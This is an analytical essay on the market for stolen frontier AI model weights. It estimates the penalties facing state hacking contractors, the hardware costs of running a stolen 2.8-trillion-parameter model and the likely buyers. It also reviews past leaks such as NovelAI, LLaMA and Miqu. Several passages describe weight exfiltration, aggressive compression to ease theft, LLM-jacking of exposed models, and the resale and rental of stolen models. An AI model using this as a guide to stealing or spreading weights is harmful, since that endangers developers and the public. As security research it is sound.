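Despite the death sentences, insiders at Chinese institutions sell government data every day. Researchers at SpyCloud, an American security company, followed hundreds of Chinese-language Telegram channels where brokers offer such data, and described the trade in The CyberWire's *The hidden cost of data hoarding* (2025). A basic search for someone's personal details is often free or costs about $1. For much more, an insider will use a work computer to look up a person's phone location, call records or arrest record.

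The brokers advertise for insiders at police bureaus, banks and the three big state telecommunications companies. They promise up to 10,000 yuan a day, about $1,400, and in some cases 70,000 yuan. The median after-tax income in China was about 33,000 yuan a year. The brokers also say there is little risk of dismissal or arrest.

These are recruiting advertisements, so the pay and the safety may be exaggerated. SpyCloud's *Pantsless Data* also mentions brokers who claim to have signed agreements with the telecommunications companies, but nobody has published such an agreement. Still, the trade has lasted. In a January 2026 interview with Pandagle, *Facing Hardened Defenses vs Easy Incentives*, SpyCloud's Aurora Johnson was still describing corrupt insiders who sell their access.

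An insider who earned 10,000 yuan a day for 100 days a year would make about $140,000. If getting caught would cost the insider $1 million, the work is profitable on average if the yearly chance of getting caught is below about 12%. China can impose far heavier penalties, but the threat is a weak deterrent if the government rarely finds the seller or doesn't care enough to look.

Some brokers refuse to sell information about government employees, presumably because they expect the state to care more about such sales. Others sell data on party officials, soldiers and even the state's own hackers. So the government apparently can't fully protect information it has strong reasons to protect.

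The contractors' own secrets leak too. In May 2025 someone on a criminal forum offered staff records, internal chats and passwords for 242 hacked routers, supposedly from companies behind Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking campaign. SpyCloud's *State Secrets for Sale* found that parts of the sample matched other records, but couldn't establish where the data came from. The earlier leak of i-Soon's files probably came from an unhappy employee, according to a researcher quoted in KrebsOnSecurity's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024). DomainTools' *The Knownsec Leak* (2026) describes how someone posted documents from Knownsec, another Chinese contractor, on GitHub in November 2025.

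China doesn't seem to have announced a punishment for any of these three leaks. It may not know who was responsible, or it may have punished them quietly. Either way, an employee of a Chinese contractor considering copying a model can find several recent leaks but no public record of anyone being punished for them.

### Whether the buyer changes the offence

A government may not mind if a contractor sells weights that the government never asked for, as with the unwanted data that Chinese hackers allegedly sold to third parties. But if the government ordered the theft, it was probably paying for an advantage over its rivals, and a sale would give some of that advantage away. A sale could also reveal that the government was behind the theft.

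Who buys the file probably matters as much as where it came from. Vrublevsky, who testified at Mikhailov's trial and was not a neutral witness, said the treason was telling a foreign citizen about an active FSB investigation, whatever the information was. By that reasoning, a contractor could commit treason even by selling a stolen American model to an American ally's intelligence agency.

The buyer's identity only partly explains the Chinese sentences. Shen, who dealt with foreign companies, got two years more than Tang, who had trained abroad as a spy. The harm done also seems to matter. Huang received the maximum penalty, which Chinese law reserves for espionage causing "serious harm". Prosecutors could easily argue that reselling a stolen frontier model caused such harm, especially if the model was unreleased.

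Selling to a criminal group looks more like the private crime that patrons tolerate, provided the group attacks only foreigners. If the group uses the model to rob banks in the patron's own country, the contractor has helped break the main rule of the Russian bargain. If the buyer is another office of the contractor's own government, the sale may be only a contract dispute.

However, the contractor cannot control where the model goes next. Suppose its patron would cancel $500,000 of work over a sale to criminals, but would impose a loss of $20 million if the model reached a foreign intelligence agency. If there is a 10% chance that the criminals pass it on to such an agency, the expected L is 0.9 × $500,000 + 0.1 × $20 million, or about $2.5 million, which is nearly five times what the contractor would have estimated from the first buyer alone.

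### Contracts, protection and travel

A government that wants to avoid a trial can stop giving the contractor work. Spreadsheets that apparently came from VenusTech, a large Chinese security company, give some idea of how much income the contractor would lose. SpyCloud reads them as listing monthly prices of 30,000 to 85,000 yuan for data from hacked organisations. One line seems to offer four deliveries a month from the South Korean parliament's email server for 65,000 yuan, or about $9,000.

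A contractor with 20 such contracts would take in about $2.2 million a year. Suppose a quarter of that is profit it couldn't earn elsewhere, the interest rate is 5%, and the business would otherwise last five years on average. By Shapiro and Stiglitz's formula, losing the patron would then cost the owner about $2.2 million. An employee would lose only a job, and i-Soon's employees complained to each other about long hours and low pay.

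A hacker may value a government's protection more than its contracts. For a fugitive like Belan, that protection may be all that keeps him out of prison. The government can withdraw it by letting the police pursue old crimes it had overlooked, without having to mention the weights. Recorded Future reports that Russian agencies use ordinary policing powers to harass criminals who don't give them enough help.

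But protection is unreliable, so losing it matters somewhat less than it first appears. Grigory Tsaregorodtsev, an FSB officer in Perm, took a $1.7 million bribe to shield hackers who sold stolen card data. The Interior Ministry arrested them anyway in 2022, and they informed on him. In 2024 a court sentenced him to nine years in prison and fined him about $3.5 million. DFRLab suggests that the FSB may have let him be prosecuted partly because he had failed to deliver the protection he sold, which hurt its business with other hackers.

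Losing the ability to travel matters less to many contractors, because American charges have already made travel dangerous for them. But if a contractor has not been named by any foreign government, and the government that hires it drops it and the story gets out, its staff could face arrest abroad as well as trouble at home.

### Punishments that stay secret

China executed Huang in May 2016 but revealed this only in 2024, in a television documentary for its annual National Security Education Day. State television had also announced the death sentence as part of that campaign, according to Macau Daily Times. The government publicised these cases to frighten people, and it doesn't make documentaries about people who only lose a job or get a warning, so the publicised punishments are probably harsher than average.

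States hide severe treatment too. Recorded Future learned of several detentions of Conti members from the leaked chats of a related gang, and many of these never appeared in the Russian or English-language press. A state whose contractor resells stolen weights has an extra reason for secrecy, because a public trial might amount to admitting that the state had stolen them. It could charge the contractor with fraud or ordinary hacking instead. Some Russian or Chinese cybercrime convictions may already be disguised punishments for disloyalty, and outsiders have no good way to tell which ones.

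The evidence of tolerance is also slanted, because most of it comes from American officials, who want to embarrass rival governments. The China Project's *DOJ sanctions 5 Chinese hackers operating with ‘tacit’ state support* reports that when American officials charged the APT41 hackers, one accused the Chinese Communist Party of "making China safe for cybercriminals" who attack computers abroad. These officials might not know if a Chinese agency had privately disciplined one of its hackers.

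Contractors are deterred by the punishment they expect, and the publicity directly affects that expectation. An outsider who knows only the official stories may overestimate L. Someone who has worked for the ministry for ten years and seen colleagues sell things on the side without being punished could estimate it to be much lower.

### A range for L

L in the break-even rule is the average loss a patron imposes on the contractors it catches, including those it doesn't punish. If a patron imposes a $10 million loss on one in five of them and nothing on the rest, L is $2 million.

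Prison terms are fairly easy to convert into dollars. Ignoring interest, a hacker who earns $100,000 a year and values a year of freedom at the same amount would lose $2.8 million from a 14-year sentence and $4.4 million from a 22-year one. A company owner who earns five times as much and values freedom five times as highly would lose $14 million and $22 million.

Death is harder to put a dollar value on, since most people wouldn't accept certain execution for any sum. But people do take small risks of death for money. A contractor that would want $100,000 to accept an extra 1% chance of execution behaves as if L were $10 million, and one that would want $500,000 behaves as if L were $50 million.

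| Seller's government | Sale to a foreign intelligence agency | Sale to criminals |
|---|---|---|
| China | $3 million to $50 million | $0 to $10 million |
| Russia | $1 million to $25 million | $0 to $5 million |
| United States | $5 million to $16 million | Probably similar |

For sales to foreign agencies, the lower Chinese figure comes from the 15-year sentence and the lower Russian figure comes from the time Dokuchaev served. The upper Russian figure combines 22 years of an owner's life with the loss of the business. The American range comes from Williams's sentence and restitution order. American prosecutors would probably treat a sale to criminals much as they treated his sales to a broker. There is no figure for Iran because the evidence shows only that some hackers were nervous.

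The column for criminal buyers is mostly guesswork. Its lower figures assume that the patron ignores sales to criminals, and its upper figures assume that it treats one in five of them as a betrayal and punishes it as severely as a sale to a foreign agency.

Selling to a foreign state carries a heavier punishment than selling to criminals, but the price may rise by even more. If L were $20 million, a contractor who sold an unreleased model to a foreign agency for $20 million would gain on average if q were below 50%. The junior employee in the earlier example has a much smaller L, but would gain on average from a $25,000 sale to criminals only if q were below 4.8%.

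## Hardware calculations of who could run a stolen model

Buyers of stolen weights also need computers to run them, and the more those computers cost, the less a buyer on a fixed budget will offer for the weights. Frontier developers don't publish their models' sizes, so the best stand-in is the largest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. 刘 (2026), in *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新*, calls it the largest open model in the world, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that anyone could download it by November 5.

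Its abilities are also fairly close to the frontier. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. It did less well on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how they handle real users' tasks. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that it came 13th overall. A closed frontier model could be considerably larger or smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

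### Memory, chips and rent

Moonshot's 4-bit file takes up 1.56 terabytes instead of the expected 1.4 because the company stores some parts of the model in more than 4 bits.

The model runs at a useful speed only if the whole file fits in the memory of specialised chips called accelerators, or GPUs. *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), by the GPU rental company Spheron, calculates how many the model needs at 4, 8 and 16 bits per parameter. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so six would hold the 4-bit weights. But B300 servers usually have eight, and the spare memory is useful for storing the text of conversations in progress.

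| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | B300 chips (in servers of eight) | Monthly rent in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.56 terabytes | 8 | $39,000 to $63,000 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 16 | $79,000 to $127,000 |
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 24 | $118,000 to $190,000 |

The lower rents are Spheron's prices on November 12 for chips that the owner can take back without notice. The higher rents use the market estimate of $10.85 per chip per hour in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). These prices are volatile, and Spheron saw the rent for one older chip double in an afternoon.

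Purchase prices are harder to find. EconoTimes reports that Chinese filings list a rack of 72 GB300s, chips closely related to the B300, as security for a $14 million loan. If the rack is worth the amount of the loan, eight of its chips are worth about $1.6 million, or roughly two years' rent at the higher rate. This is a very rough estimate, because the loan amount may differ from the rack's price and American export controls probably make these chips more expensive in China.

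Moonshot trained its model to work well at 4 bits. A stolen model might come in 8 or 16 bits, and the buyer would then have to either rent two or three times as many chips or compress the model and lose some quality. A larger model, with 10 trillion parameters at 8 bits, would need five B300 servers, which would rent for about $317,000 a month at the higher rate.

### The cost of one user and of thousands of agents

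Most published speed tests used Kimi K3, the slightly older model that Moonshot trained further to make K3.1 Pro. The two are the same size. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, reports that a single user gets 118 tokens a second on 16 GB300 chips and 111 on eight.

If B300s match that speed, a lone user of one server can produce about 400,000 tokens an hour. At the November rents, this would cost $135 to $217 per million tokens, compared with the $15 per million that Moonshot charges for K3's answers on its own service. Speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all at once, would cut this cost to between $45 and $73 per million.

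Sharing the server reduces the cost much further. Spheron ran K3.1 Pro on eight B300s with 64 requests at once and got 2,073 tokens a second in total, about 19 times what a single user gets alone. Each request received about 32 tokens a second, and the cost fell to $6.65 per million tokens. Sharing helps because the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, and a single fetch can serve many requests.

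At that rate, 1,000 agents working constantly would need 16 servers, which would cost $630,000 to $1 million a month to rent. For 10,000 agents, the rent would be $6.2 million to $9.9 million a month.

Faster agents would cost more. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports tests in which raising each user's speed from 30 to 200 tokens a second cut each chip's total output by about three quarters. Agents that spend much of their time waiting for other programs to finish would cost less, because several could share the capacity of one.

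### Why fitting in memory is not enough

A buyer who can't get B300s could load the model onto older chips, but it might be too slow to be worth using. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) describes running K3 on 32 H100s, a popular older Nvidia chip, for $64 an hour. The model fitted with memory to spare and answered correctly, but a single user got only 5.8 tokens a second, and four users got 14 between them.

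That is about $3,100 per million tokens for the single user. An agent that wrote 5,000 tokens before each action would take 14 minutes to write them, compared with 45 seconds on eight of the newer chips.

K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, but the next token may need different ones, so all 2.8 trillion have to stay in memory. Hyperstack's test spread the model over four machines, which had to exchange results over an ordinary network at every step. The H100 also has to convert 4-bit weights before it can calculate with them.

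The server was also short of memory for conversations. It had room for only about 140,000 tokens across all its users, although the model accepts prompts of up to a million. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* notes that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, eight times the minimum number of B300s.

Older chips aren't getting cheaper to rent. Nvidia's finance chief said in November that customers were renewing leases on H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price, according to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026).

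### Ord's argument and the small group

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that stolen weights are worth less when a model needs heavy computation each time it is used. Ord supposes that developers stop increasing their spending on training and instead let models reason for longer, using perhaps 100 times as much computation per task. A thief would then save only the cost of training, which falls about fourfold each year for a model of a given quality, and would still have to pay to run the model. For anyone using the model at its developer's scale, the running costs would be much higher than the training cost.

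Kimi's figures support this for large users. At $6.65 per million tokens, running costs would equal GPT-4's training cost after 11.7 trillion tokens. The 10,000 agents above would generate that many tokens in about 14 months, but a single server would take about 180 years.

A small group with a narrow aim would work at a much smaller scale. Three months on one B300 server would cost between $116,000 and $187,000 and could produce 16 billion tokens. If one attempt to find a flaw in a piece of software takes 10 million tokens, the group could make about 1,600 attempts, which could be plenty if it needs only one good exploit.

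Ord similarly argues, when discussing regulation, that someone could spend 100,000 times the usual computation on a few important tasks and get results that would otherwise need a much better model. By Ord's rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in computation at the time of use is worth about a fivefold increase in training computation, so this would be like training the model with about 3,000 times as much computation. Ord acknowledges that, in practice, most methods for using extra computation stop helping well before that.

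The argument also depends on how developers use the extra computation. Moonshot says it made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more training. The benefit of that training is stored in the weights, so a thief who steals them gets it without paying for the training.

Running costs also have less effect on the sale price than you might expect from Ord's argument, because a free open-weight model of the same size costs just as much to run. These costs would put off a buyer who could use an ordinary account instead, but they wouldn't affect a choice between stolen weights and an open-weight model such as Kimi.

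### Software, design details and staff

A buyer of stolen weights might have none of the help that made K3 easy to set up. Moonshot and others had published almost everything a K3 user needs. Hyperstack had the model answering questions within an hour of renting the machines and spent about $55. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes a company that ran the model from its release day without a special arrangement with Moonshot.

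Software could be the buyer's biggest obstacle. Most of K3's layers reduce a conversation to a summary of fixed size, while the others keep a record of every token. The vLLM team had to redesign part of its program to manage both, and used some code that Moonshot had released. If a closed model's design is just as unusual, the buyer will need the developer's software or engineers who can write a replacement.

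The engineers would also have to work out the model's design. The weights would reveal some of it, such as the number of layers, but probably not every setting. For example, K3 has 896 groups of parameters called experts and uses 16 of them for each token, plus two that are always active. The weights would show the 896 experts, but not how many to use for each token.

A buyer would also have to format conversations correctly. K3 is designed to receive its own earlier reasoning with each new message, and Hyperstack warns that its answers can become very unstable without it. A buyer who didn't know about such a requirement might think the seller had supplied a damaged model.

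Agents also need tools for running programs and searching files, but these seem to be a smaller problem. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports scores of 67.5 on a programming test with the company's own tools and 67.3 with a simpler alternative.

A buyer without engineers could hire a cloud company to run the model. CoreWeave, for example, runs models from weights that customers upload and charges by the hour for each chip. Such a service may not support an unpublished model design, though, and the buyer would have to put the stolen weights on another company's computers.

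The contractor could make the sale easier by including the developer's software. Banerjee thinks anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the developer's technical secrets too. Buyers with money but few engineers, such as a small country's intelligence agency, would pay the most extra for the software.

### Five kinds of buyer

| Buyer | Could it run the model? | Would it want to? | Could it pay for the file and the computers? |
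|---|---|---|---|
| State | Yes, though some could run only a few servers | Yes, for spying, hacking or research | Yes |
| AI firm | Yes, on a large scale | Perhaps, to learn from it in secret | Yes |
| Cloud operator | Yes, on a large scale | Rarely | Yes |
| Organised criminals | Yes, on a few rented servers | Some would, mainly for hacking | Only the richest groups |
| Individual | For a few hours at a time | Rarely | Almost never |

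Governments without an AI industry are better customers than the earlier discussion of prices suggested. They may have no large data centre, but an intelligence agency could do a lot with one server. The $1.6 million for hardware is also small next to the $10 million or more that a state might pay for an unreleased model. These calculations give little support to Banerjee's assumption that only countries racing to build advanced AI would buy stolen weights.

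States under export controls would have more trouble. Nvidia recently told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries as Washington tightened the rules on Chinese access to chips, according to EconoTimes. But *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of SGLang, another program for running models, includes instructions for using 32 cards from the Chinese company Huawei. A stolen model would probably need extra work to run on them.

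AI firms already have the chips and engineers to run a stolen model. To train its own model on the stolen model's answers, a firm could generate a billion tokens of them on one server in less than six days for about $6,650. The same number of tokens would cost $15,000 at K3's public price. That saving is trivial for an AI firm, so if it bought the weights at all, it would be for secrecy and unlimited use.

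Cloud operators could run the model most cheaply but have little reason to buy it. They make money by selling computing to the public, and the developer could recognise its model on a public service. Banerjee suggests training models to respond to a secret phrase so the developer can check. A cloud operator is more likely to host a stolen model by accident, after a customer uploads it under another name.

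For criminals, the hardware can cost more than the file. TeamPCP's reported income from extortion might have paid for a month on one server. At the higher rent, a gang with $200,000 that wanted to use the model for three months would have about $10,000 left to buy it. Ransomware groups that make millions could easily afford both the hardware and the file.

Individuals can't run a model this large on home computers, as 问舟 points out. They could rent a B300 server for five hours, which costs $270 to $434, and some enthusiasts would probably enjoy trying a secret model for an evening. But the price of the stolen weights would put off nearly all of them, and they can run Kimi for only the cost of the server.

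### Hijacked computers

LLM-jacking, the theft of access to AI models, can also give criminals free computing power. In *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, Markovic (2026) describes an attack program that searches the internet for unprotected AI models and uses them to plan break-ins, while the owners pay for the computing. The security company Symantec discovered the program by setting up a decoy AI service, which received more than 127,000 outside requests, mostly from people or programs looking for models they could use.

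These criminals get a model along with the computer. Running a stolen frontier model on hijacked machines would be much harder. A group would need at least eight of the most expensive chips, linked together, and would have to load 1.56 terabytes without the owner noticing. Spheron warns that the whole model stops working if one chip becomes unavailable. The group might manage this for a few hours or days, but couldn't depend on it for months of work.

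Employees who run a data centre, or officials who control a government one, could hide the use of a server for longer. They would also need access to the stolen file, so this route seems most useful to buyers who already have someone inside a data centre.

### Renting out access instead of selling a copy

The contractor could also keep the file, run the model itself and charge others to use it. This avoids the falling prices that Coase and Ali et al. described, because customers who never receive the file can't resell it. The contractor could keep charging as long as the model was better than the free ones. It could also offer a short trial, so customers could see what the model can do before paying a large sum.

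At ordinary prices, the business would barely cover its costs. A B300 server handling 64 requests at once produces about 7.5 million tokens an hour. If customers paid $15 per million tokens, as they do for K3, the contractor would take in $112 an hour and pay $54 to $87 an hour for the chips. To break even, it would have to keep the server busy 48% to 78% of the time, ignoring any charge for the text customers send in.

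A few customers might pay far more for a model that nobody else offers. If five each paid $50,000 a month, the contractor would make about $187,000 a month after the higher rent.

But each customer might expose the contractor. Suppose each one adds a 1% chance each month that the patron catches it. With five customers, the total risk is 4.9% a month, and if L is $10 million, the expected loss is $490,000 a month. To make a profit, the contractor would need to keep the risk from each customer below about 0.4% a month. Most of the risk in a sale comes around the time of the deal, but a rental service creates new messages, payments and computer records every day.

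The customers who would pay the most for a stolen model have good reason to refuse to use it on the contractor's server. They want a model that nobody monitors, but the contractor could read every request and might even sell the requests to someone else. A foreign intelligence agency would probably insist on having a copy of the weights.

Renting out access to the model might suit a contractor with two or three criminal customers it already trusts, particularly if it has its own server and also uses the model for hacking. Those customers could still use the model's answers for distillation, so the contractor would keep control of the file, but the file could lose some of its value.

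## Past leaks of model weights and how copies spread

A contractor that sells the file, instead of renting out access, can't control how many more copies people make. Several models have leaked since 2022, and within days no one could control the spread of their files. The leakers gave the files away, so we can't use these cases to estimate prices, but they are much better evidence of what happens to a seller's market once a copy is spreading freely.

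### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories and drawing anime pictures, launched its image generator in early October 2022. Within a week, someone had broken into its private code repositories, and the weights were free to download through the forum 4chan. Of these leaks, this one most resembles a contractor's theft, because an outsider broke in and took weights that only the company was supposed to have. Nobody seems to have publicly identified the thief.

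The model was a modified version of Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, and took up only a few gigabytes. On November 30, the company behind NovelAI asked GitHub to remove a repository that linked to the leaked files and whose name advertised a version for graphics cards with little memory. Anlatan (2022) listed 23 copies of the repository made by other users and said it had caught the repository's owner distributing its model once before.

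Hobbyists also merged the leaked model with others, blending the weights of two or more models into a new one. In *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a user who wanted to avoid the leaked weights asked the maker of a merged model whether it contained them. The maker replied that it might, but "I forgot which models I merged it with".

In August 2024, NovelAI uploaded weights of the same generation to Hugging Face for anyone to use in research or at home. The model was by then its oldest anime model.

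### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced its language model LLaMA on February 24, 2023, and sent the weights to approved researchers at universities, governments, civil society groups and companies. A week later, a 4chan user called "llamanon" posted them as a torrent, a download that users share with one another in pieces, so there is no central server to shut down. Someone then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's LLaMA page, supposedly to save the company bandwidth, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*.

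Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who publishes as shawwn, recalls finding that the leaker had accidentally included a working link to Meta's server. The torrent would have taken more than 16 hours to download, but at the link's speed of 220 megabytes a second, all four sizes of LLaMA would take about 18 minutes. Presser told everyone about the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. Ninety minutes after that, Presser had put a full copy on another storage service, and assumes that thousands of people downloaded it.

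Meta probably generated a separate link for each approved person, so it could have matched the link in the torrent to the person who received it. It doesn't seem to have named anyone, and it wouldn't discuss the leak's origin with reporters. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting the weights, but the torrent was still working several days after the leak.

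Early users thought the model was bad. Presser blamed the settings in Meta's sample code, which made LLaMA repeat itself endlessly, and published better ones. Other people compressed the smallest version until it ran on a mid-range gaming card, and one ran it on an ordinary processor at several words a second. A buyer who has to keep a stolen model secret would get none of this free help.

The leaked LLaMA weights were also easy to verify, because many people had legitimate copies. One researcher compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. The buyer of a stolen closed model would have nothing to compare it with.

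In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained in the *Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter* (2023) that Meta must have expected the model to spread. They asked how many researchers had received it and what Meta had done to track the copies. Meta nevertheless widened access with the next version, Llama 2, which it released in July 2023 free for most businesses as well as researchers. Fortune (2024) reports that the leaked model had become popular with developers, and that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its head of AI research, Joelle Pineau, wanted a wide release for Llama 2.

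### Miqu, January 2024

Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face without explanation, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that the model beat every other model except GPT-4 on one benchmark.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that the model was his company's. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, he wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model. Mensch didn't name the employee or say whether the watermark had helped find them. He commented that the poster "might consider attribution", but he didn't ask Hugging Face to remove the model.

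Some users had been preparing for a takedown. In a Hugging Face discussion called *Ethical issue(s)*, one said they would upload the model again if it disappeared, and another was already putting it on a torrent.

By January 30 a user had converted the compressed file into a format easier to modify. The conversion couldn't restore the precision that quantization had removed, but it let other people build on the model. One of them made a larger model, *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, by repeating some of the leaked model's layers. Its page credits Mistral and the leaker, and includes a joke that nobody should use it because it contains leaked weights. Featherless' *152334H/miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024) still offered the converted version to the hosting company's customers in 2026.

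### Leaks since 2024

The largest model known to have leaked is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in July 2024. The file was almost 820 gigabytes and reached 4chan just before the official release, according to GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*. Meta published the weights on July 23. The model was close to the frontier; Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks it second of the 67 models tracked at the time, and 169th of 248 now. A contractor that had stolen it on July 1 would have had about three weeks to sell it before anyone could download it for free.

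No later leak of a major closed model's weights seems to be public. In the nearest case from 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, on March 31. GitHub users cloned the code more than 8,000 times despite mass takedowns, according to The Decoder, and CPO Magazine's *Taking Stock of the Anthropic Source Code Leak* concludes that the takedown requests failed to contain it. Half a million lines might take up 20 megabytes, so a two-terabyte model would be about 100,000 times larger. Fewer people would probably copy a file of that size, but one copy that stays online is enough to keep the weights available.

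### Why copies are hard to remove

A takedown request covers one web address, which the owner has to find first. Finding copies gets harder as people modify and rename a model. Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026), which also cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the site's models have no documented parentage. Most of those models are presumably legitimate, but a leaked model's descendants could easily go unnoticed among them.

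Similarly, *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that harmful models were difficult to remove permanently. The study collected 4,216 working links to models shared by a 4chan community that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. It recommends that hosting sites concentrate on stopping people from publishing such models. The models are mostly small image generators that many people can store and use, so they are more like NovelAI's than like a frontier language model.

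### What a larger model would change

| Model | Approximate size | What people need to run it |
|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model | A few gigabytes | A gaming graphics card |
| LLaMA, smallest version | 13 gigabytes | A gaming graphics card, after compression |
| LLaMA, largest version | 130 gigabytes | One data centre chip, after compression |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 820 gigabytes | A server with eight data centre chips, after compression |
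| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.56 terabytes | A server with eight of the newest chips |

A leaked frontier model would therefore attract far fewer hobbyists. Most people couldn't run it, so fewer would test it, repair its settings or build on it. Stella Biderman, director of the research group EleutherAI, told The Verge in 2023 that hardware would be the "number one constraint" even for LLaMA. Downloading the model would be a smaller problem, since two terabytes would take about two and a half hours at the speed Presser got from Meta's server.

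This might not protect the seller's market for long. An AI firm, a university or a wealthy enthusiast could run the leaked model on a rented server and use its answers to train a small one. The small model would have only some of the original's abilities, but it could spread as easily as Miqu did.

A frontier developer would also react more forcefully to a leak than Mistral did. Meta and Mistral were already giving models away, and the leaked ones were fairly cheap to replace. A company that lost an unreleased frontier model would probably go to the police, and large hosting sites would have strong reasons to cooperate. That would keep the file off the most convenient sites, but torrents would be harder to stop.

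### How far weights can shrink

Compression can make a large file much easier to store and pass on. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then trained it a little more to recover lost accuracy. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell by only 1.6%. They describe this as 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14.

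If a trillion-parameter model could shrink as much, its two-terabyte file would be about 144 gigabytes, roughly the size of the largest LLaMA. But the evidence is weaker for larger models. At 1.52 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.5 on the same exam, compared with about 70 uncompressed. An existing compression method scored only 34.0, and guessing would score 25. The team gave this model much less repair training than the smaller one, which may explain part of the loss.

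By one estimate, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model might be compressed 160-fold. The estimate is based on how closely the restored weights matched the originals, not on tests of whether the compressed model still worked well. Multiple-choice exams are also a poor substitute for testing a model on hours of programming or hacking, where small errors can accumulate.

Compression on this scale wouldn't let home computers run a frontier model either, because the user has to expand the file before running the model, which then needs as much memory as before. The smaller file hardly matters to a contractor with a spare hard drive, but it matters more to people who want to pass the file around after a leak.

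A seller could benefit a little if a badly compressed copy leaks, because some buyers might still pay for the original. Miqu suggests that sellers can't count on this, since the leaked copy was quantized and people were delighted with it.

### What easy copying does to a seller

Presser paid nothing for LLaMA and, within hours of downloading it, was distributing it to strangers faster than the torrent could. A buyer of stolen weights could also resell copies for less than the contractor charges, as in Ali and colleagues' model.

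The contractor can't prove that it has sold only one copy, and it can't prevent the buyer from making more. Even Mistral, which had chosen its early customers and marked their copies, couldn't stop one customer's employee from publishing the model. A contractor selling stolen weights has less control than Mistral did, because it can't threaten to sue.

The more people hold a copy, the sooner one of them is likely to give it away. If each holder has a chance h of doing so in any month, and n holders act independently, the chance that the file is still private after t months is

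(1 − h)ⁿᵗ

The table assumes that h is 1% and that a buyer gains $1 million for each full month the file stays private, for at most six months, and nothing once it is public. The figures are invented to show the effect.

| Holders | Chance the file is still private after six months | Expected value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | $5.4 million |
| 20 | 30% | $3.1 million |
| 100 | 0.2% | $0.6 million |

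The buyer can't check how many people have the file, so they have to estimate. The count includes the patron, the contractor and the buyer, plus any employees with access and any earlier customers the contractor hasn't mentioned. A cautious buyer might assume 20 holders and offer $3.1 million, even if there are only three.

A free release brings the price of the file to zero. Coase's buyers wait because they expect the price to fall. Anyone offered LLaMA on the day Meta announced it would have had to wait only a week to get it free. TeamPCP's threat to publish unsold files also gave buyers a reason to wait. People can still charge for running the model, as Featherless does with Miqu, but anyone with a suitable server can enter that business.

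The person who ends the market by releasing the weights publicly may not care about money. Miqu's leaker apparently acted out of enthusiasm, and the LLaMA leaker seems to have asked for nothing. A contractor can't prevent such a release by paying its customers or offering them a discount. The developer can also end the market by publishing the model, as Meta did with Llama 3.1, even if it doesn't know that a thief is trying to sell it.

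### Buyers with a reason to keep quiet

The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu had little to lose if others got the model, but a buyer who has paid millions for an advantage would lose it by sharing the model. Suppose a foreign intelligence agency expects to gain $1 million a month from a stolen model for six months, and somebody offers it $500,000 for a copy. If selling creates a 20% chance that the file becomes public immediately, the agency's expected loss is $1.2 million, which is more than the offer, so it should refuse. A criminal group that makes $50,000 a month from the same model over the same period would expect to lose only $60,000, so it should sell.

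The time each model took to leak fits this reasoning, though two cases can't establish it. LLaMA went to a broad group of researchers and leaked in a week. Mistral gave Miqu to a few selected customers, who presumably wanted to use it before their competitors could. Mensch said Miqu's main training finished the day the company released Mistral 7B, in late September 2023. The model therefore stayed private for about four months, though customers may have received it some time after the training finished.

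Public leaks are also a biased sample, because a copy that nobody shares never appears on Hugging Face or 4chan. Spies or companies may have held stolen weights for years without outsiders knowing. We therefore can't use the speed of LLaMA's spread to estimate how often private buyers would leak their copies.

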